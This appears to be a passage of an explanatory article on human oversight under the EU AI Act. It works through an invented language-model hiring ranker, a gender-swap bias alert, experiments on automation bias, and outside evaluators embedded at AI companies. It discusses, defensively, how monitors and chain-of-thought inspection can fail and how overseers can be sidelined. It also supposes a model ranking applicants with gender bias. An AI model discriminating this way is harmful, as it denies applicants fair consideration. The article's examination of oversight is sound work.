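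Hogan Lovells, another law firm, warns that under the draft, a general-purpose chatbot may also count as high-risk if its documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An employer that builds its own CV-sifting agent on a general-purpose model may also take on a provider's duties, according to Data Protection Report.

### Five things an overseer must be able to do

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies them to an invented system in which a language model ranks job applicants:

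| Article 14(4) | Example in hiring |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it handles unusual careers poorly, and notice if rankings shift after an update |
| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Read an application before accepting its rank |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 82 is meaningfully better than 79 |
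| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Invite someone whom the model ranked too low |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the process before rejections go out |

The provider must build the necessary oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The design should include suitable "human-machine interface tools". For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. It does not require a second reviewer for decisions about job applicants.

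Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must also write instructions that cover the system's expected accuracy, its known risks, its oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must follow these instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

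### Internal states or output logs

None of these three articles mentions activations, token probabilities or written reasoning. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account when interpreting the output. On a narrow reading, a provider could therefore comply by supplying clear instructions, a good interface and output logs.

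A broader reading starts from the word "effectively" in Article 14. Writing about over-reliance, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that effectiveness is the legal standard, so taking measures without checking that they work isn't enough. If the same standard applies to interpretation tools, output logs are inadequate whenever an overseer can't use them to detect the anomalies that Article 14 mentions. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, links explainability techniques to several paragraphs of Article 13, but it presents them as practices that can help a provider comply.

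The narrow reading seems closer to the text. A software company that builds on another company's closed model usually can't obtain the activations, so a general duty to display internal states would exclude most closed models from high-risk uses. Lawmakers would probably have stated such a large restriction explicitly. A log that records only each applicant's rank would probably fail on either reading, because it would hardly help a recruiter interpret the ranking. A display of internal states that misled the recruiter might also fail.

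Official guidance has not settled the question. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's May draft covers only classification and that guidance on compliance will follow. European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard on human oversight, which was open for comment until October 7, 2026. The drafters evidently don't expect all oversight to be live. The table of contents of their draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review as kinds of oversight, and it includes a section on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

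### An alert about one applicant

Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the employer plans to interview the 40 that a language model ranks highest. As a safeguard, the hiring software has the model rank each application again with a name typical of the other gender, and raises an alert if the change moves the applicant across the cut-off. The model ranks one woman 55th under her own name and 31st under a man's, which triggers an alert.

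The alert should reach the recruiter responsible for oversight before the employer sends any rejections. Articles 14 and 26 set no deadline for her decision. Hiring usually leaves days for a review, whereas OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to establish that a critical alarm is false. The software can therefore hold the shortlist until she has decided.

She needs more evidence than the two ranks, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If repeated runs under the woman's own name put her anywhere from 25th to 60th, the two ranks are weak evidence that gender mattered. If the woman always ranks between 52nd and 58th under her own name and between 28th and 34th under a man's name, the name very probably influenced her rank.

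A probe like TalkTuner's might show that the model represents the applicant as a woman, but not that this affected her rank. Changing her name tests for an effect directly and needs no access to the model's internals, but it tests only one clue to her gender. The model could still infer her gender from a women's football team on her CV. A provider with access to the activations could steer the model along a "gender" direction and see whether the ranking changed. That might cover more of these clues, provided the direction represented gender and little else.

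The recruiter can then add the woman to the interview list. This doesn't help other applicants, so the recruiter also needs a way to reach someone who can stop the whole process. Article 26 requires the employer to inform the provider and the authorities and to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

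*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that oversight is proved by a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened, rather than by an organizational chart.

Alerts about groups are harder to judge. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider states that its system selects every group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men:

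0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The result falls below the threshold, but chance could easily explain it, because inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. If the system had invited 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The interface should therefore show the counts used to calculate the ratio.

Even with large numbers, the recruiter has to decide whether the difference is unfair. The 80 per cent threshold is the provider's own choice. EU non-discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer should follow the law rather than the provider's threshold.

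### Authority without the freedom to use it

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes several cases in which people had the formal power to correct a system but rarely used it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override its decisions, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

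Australia's Robodebt system, which sent debt notices to people on welfare, had a similar weakness. Staff had to review the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for issuing more, and a better display would not have removed that pressure. OpenAI's staff likewise investigated the June 27 alert and let the test continue.

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Overseers need a way to intervene, relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. Live inspection mainly helps with information. To meet the other three conditions, an employer has to give recruiters enough time and make sure nobody penalizes them for a justified override.

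### Automation bias

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Lawyers could read the requirement in two ways.

On the weaker reading, a warning in the instructions or on the screen is enough. The wording gives this reading some support, since a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. The provider also can't control how tired or overworked an employer's recruiters are. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will settle for a warning. By their standard of effectiveness, the provider has to take measures that reduce the bias. They also think deployers share the duty to the extent that deployers control the causes of the bias, such as workload and training.

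The stronger reading would be hard to enforce. One bad decision can't prove automation bias, because the recruiter might have made the same mistake unaided. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine working conditions and decision timestamps. If the recruiter approved all 400 rankings in ten minutes, she spent 1.5 seconds on each on average.

### Experiments on catching mistakes

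Showing people how a model works can make them worse at noticing its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the prediction. When the model had few inputs, seeing the calculation helped people anticipate its predictions. But it also made them less able to detect and correct the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

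In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. The model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. This suggests giving the recruiter evidence she can check, such as the CV passage that supports a claim, rather than a fluent justification of the rank.

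Wrong recommendations from software can mislead experts too. The EDPS describes a study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when the software recommended the wrong treatment and added a simple explanation. In another study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and wrong suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience.

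The EDPS recommends that systems provide confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision, but warns that explanations can create false confidence. Confidence scores also need testing, since Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighting improbable tokens did not help the programmers they studied.

A larger experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS also describes, is closer to the recruiter's situation. It involved 1,400 professionals and covered hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A correct alert about discrimination may therefore change little if the recruiter believes her employer would prefer not to know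 about it.

None of these experiments tested readings from inside a language model. The MIT trial with 246 users did, but it compared participants' ratings with the display's own scores, not with independently known errors. A better test would plant known errors in a batch of rankings and count both the errors that people correct and the good rankings that they overturn. Suppose 20 of 200 rankings are wrong, and two groups of recruiters get these results:

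| | Errors corrected | Good rankings overturned | Wrong outcomes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the display | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| With the display | 15 | 30 | 35 |

The display helped recruiters catch more errors but more than doubled the number of wrong outcomes. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias could cause such overcorrection. The draft European standard covers testing for automation bias. These tests would be more useful if they also measured unnecessary overrides.

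### Evaluators inside the AI companies

The recruiter can inspect only what the software company shows her, and that company may know little about the underlying model. Outside evaluators can get more access to the model, but only with the developer's permission. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but both commitments are voluntary.

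METR already had some of this access. Its report on the risks from AI agents inside companies (METR, 2026) drew on tests of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' chains of thought. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control.

METR also used its access to criticize a company publicly. To review part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's initial *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem, METR thought, was that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk.

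In October Anthropic went further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
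| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. But customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits.

Keeping customer data off limits protects users' privacy, but it also prevents METR from reading customers' conversations to check whether Anthropic's monitors missed something. Anthropic could partly address this by giving evaluators conversations that users have agreed to share, although those users might not be typical. The restriction on architecture details could matter too, because an evaluator who doesn't know that a model is a looped transformer, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly is, may trust its chain of thought too much.

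Companies have some reason for wanting secrecy, because a report on a model's weaknesses could help competitors or attackers. But judging a risk may require information that a company regards as a trade secret. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open in negotiations.

OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. According to CNBC, OpenAI was still finalizing its contracts with outside assessors in October.

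The evaluators' independence is also in question, since the companies choose who inspects them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and computing credits from the companies.
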